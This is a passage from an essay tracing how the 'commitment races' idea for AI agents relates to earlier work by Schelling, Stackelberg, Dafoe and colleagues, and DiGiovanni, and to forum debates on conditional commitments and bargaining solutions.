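Apparently the same reader later commented that the first half of the book sketched the problem without solving it. That is a fair description of chapter 2. Chapter 7 comes closer to a solution by discussing threats that the threatener carries out only some of the time, but someone halfway through the book may not have reached it. Chapter 9, on surprise attack, comes closest to describing a race, but at least one other forum member skimmed parts of it because of the equations.

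Schelling also lists the speed of commitment among the ways two sides to a threat can differ. This is a little closer to claim 2 than his remark that the game is not a foot race. But he means that one side may be able to commit faster than the other, and doesn't describe both sides committing too early because each is trying to keep up with the other.

### The research agendas of 2020

Researchers took up the name quickly. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict, which appeared on the forum in December 2019, links to Kokotajlo's post in its reference list.

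*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) discusses the commitment problem, the difficulty of making credible promises, rather than commitment races. For example, a driver in heavy traffic may be willing to let another car cross the lane, but only if that car is sure not to stay there. The paper's first draft dates from August 2019, the same month as Kokotajlo's post, so the work probably began independently of it.

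Dafoe and colleagues classify commitments by whether one party or several make them, and by whether they are conditional. A driver who throws out the steering wheel makes a unilateral, unconditional commitment. A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who commits to cooperate if and only if the other does makes a unilateral, conditional one. In these terms, the danger in Kokotajlo's race comes mainly from unilateral commitments, and the agents could avoid the race by making only joint commitments.

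Dafoe and colleagues list reputation, delegation, contracts and hardware as commitment devices. Schelling's essay has examples of the first three. Dafoe and colleagues also warn that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce.

Their section on commitment sent at least one reader back to older economics, to the games that Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced in 1934. In these games a leader fixes its strategy before a follower moves. One example has these payoffs, with the leader's first:

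| | Follower plays C | Follower plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the players choose simultaneously, the leader plays A, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower plays C, and the leader gets 2. Now suppose the leader commits itself to tossing a coin between A and B. The follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D, so it plays D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average. But once the follower has chosen D, the leader would get 4 by playing A instead of tossing the coin. The reader found nothing in this literature about what makes the leader keep its commitment, because the models assume that it does. Stackelberg's theory therefore explains why commitment is valuable, but doesn't help decide whether AI systems could make credible commitments.

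### The missing bargaining models

DiGiovanni's 2026 sketch of a bargaining model draws on more of the older literature than Kokotajlo's post does. He uses "bargaining" in Schelling's broad sense, which covers any attempt to settle a dispute over resources, from lawsuits to diplomacy. For the technical meaning of "private information", he cites a 1995 article by James Fearon, a political scientist who studies why states fight wars that both sides would rather avoid. The only older work he builds into the model itself is Tennenholtz's on program games, and he drops several of its assumptions.

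Neither DiGiovanni's model nor Kokotajlo's post mentions Crawford, Muthoo, Dutta, or Ellingsen and Miettinen, and the discussion of the post doesn't seem to mention them either. A reader who starts with Schelling can find their work without much difficulty. Myerson, for instance, refers readers to Crawford's 1991 essay on Schelling's contributions.

Their work bears on one of DiGiovanni's simplifications. He assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information, and he expects that relaxing this would barely change which remedies look best. He may be right, but in Dutta's 2011 model, how often anyone would need a remedy depends on whether commitments are all or nothing. A reader of DiGiovanni's model raised much the same question fifteen years after Dutta, and suggested making an overlap between demands harmful but not disastrous.

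DiGiovanni has a reason not to rely on these models. They assume that the players reach an equilibrium, and he thinks a good theory of bargaining between AI systems has to start by dropping that assumption. The older results would still be a useful comparison with his own case, because they show what happens when agents do predict each other correctly.

### Arguments that people had twice

On one view, the name "commitment races" wasted effort because people reargued points that others had already settled. The discussion of the 2019 post has several examples. One reader objected that Kokotajlo undervalued conditional commitments. The reader argued that committing too early is a mistake only because the agent may be wrong about the world, so the agent can make its commitment depend on what it later learns. It could even add an exception for any agent that turns out to have made some particular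 commitment.

Kokotajlo replied that choosing the exceptions takes thought. While thinking, the agent may realise that a certain type of opponent will threaten it no matter what, and a "coward" will then make an exception for that type.

This is much the same proposal as the prenuptial scheme that LessWrong members had discussed. Neither side referred to program games, which would have made the argument more precise. The commitment folk theorem partly supports both sides, because it shows that conditional commitments make good agreements possible but don't determine how the gains are divided.

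Another reader proposed committing only to a procedure. When two agents meet, they would first agree on a model of the world and then apply a bargaining solution, such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky. This separates the need to think more from the choice among equilibria, so it partly weakens claim 6, because an agent can commit now and settle the facts later. But the reader acknowledged that the agents must still accept the same solution. In the example of the ten units, both AIs could agree on every fact and still demand a total of 11.25 units. Kokotajlo thought the proposal might be reasonable, but he had seen other commitments that looked good turn out to be dangerous, and he wanted stronger reasons to think this one was safe.

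A third objection was that an agent able to bind itself firmly would be far more hesitant to do so than a person would be. Kokotajlo answered that each agent still gains by committing sooner than is good for all of them. In the demand games, the prospect of a very harmful clash makes players hesitate, but firm commitments alone do not.

One question about the older theory led to a correction. A reader asked how the folk theorem showed that the first player to commit could control the other in repeated games, and Kokotajlo answered that he hadn't meant to suggest the theorem proved this. The proof assumes that everyone expects punishment for departing from some arrangement. If both players expect the first player to punish any departure from the arrangement it prefers, that player gets its way, and an early, credible commitment is one way to create that expectation.

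These exchanges are short, so they can't have wasted much time. It would be more serious if a research project had failed because nobody had read Crawford, but there is no documented example of this. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* partly failed within days, but its flaw concerned agents that commit without thinking about how others will respond, and the older models don't cover such agents.

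Kokotajlo also said he was more excited about analogies with human history, such as how elites exploit other people, than about the usual approach through game theory and Nash bargaining, though he considered both useful. He mentioned cultures in which people could swear oaths and lost status if they broke them, and suggested comparing how well different ideas of fairness have worked between strangers. Schelling also argued from cases, and might have been sympathetic to this approach.

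### What the name brought

The other view is that the name drew people to a neglected risk. More than 80 forum posts and comments link to *The Commitment Races problem*, though some are the same text on two sites. The latest is from May 2026. They include a December 2019 fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory behind AI risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists *The Commitment Races problem* on its website. The links are evidence of attention, but most don't show that anyone did anything differently.

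The boomerang protocol opens by citing Kokotajlo's post as the reason to think commitment races may be a severe problem, so the name led to at least one new proposal. The post also prompted a reader to find the forum's 2009 discussions, which Kokotajlo then acknowledged. Another reader first thought the post only restated the difficulty of making AI safe, then concluded that many of the systems people might build could fall into such traps by accident. This reader also knew of groups of people who had ended up punishing each other because they were coordinating on slightly different principles.

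The post drew attention but didn't quickly lead to progress. About a year later, Kokotajlo wrote that he considered the problem even more important but had done little to advance work on it. The theorems on safe Pareto improvements came from research that began before he named the problem.

The name also brought bargaining and decision theory into one discussion. One forum proposal treats an agent's choice of decision theory as a strategic move. Suppose Alice adopts a theory under which she always swerves once she has worked out that Bob's theory has him go straight. Bob then does best to adopt a theory under which he always goes straight, and to make this obvious. If Alice instead adopts a theory under which she rewards Bob most when he plainly does his part in what she considers the best joint plan, he does best to do that part.

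In Schelling's terms, Alice is choosing her own way of reasoning as her delegate. This lets her apply Schelling's advice to an agent that others can predict. But the proposal works only if Alice settles on her theory before Bob settles on his, and it relies on her view of which plan is best.
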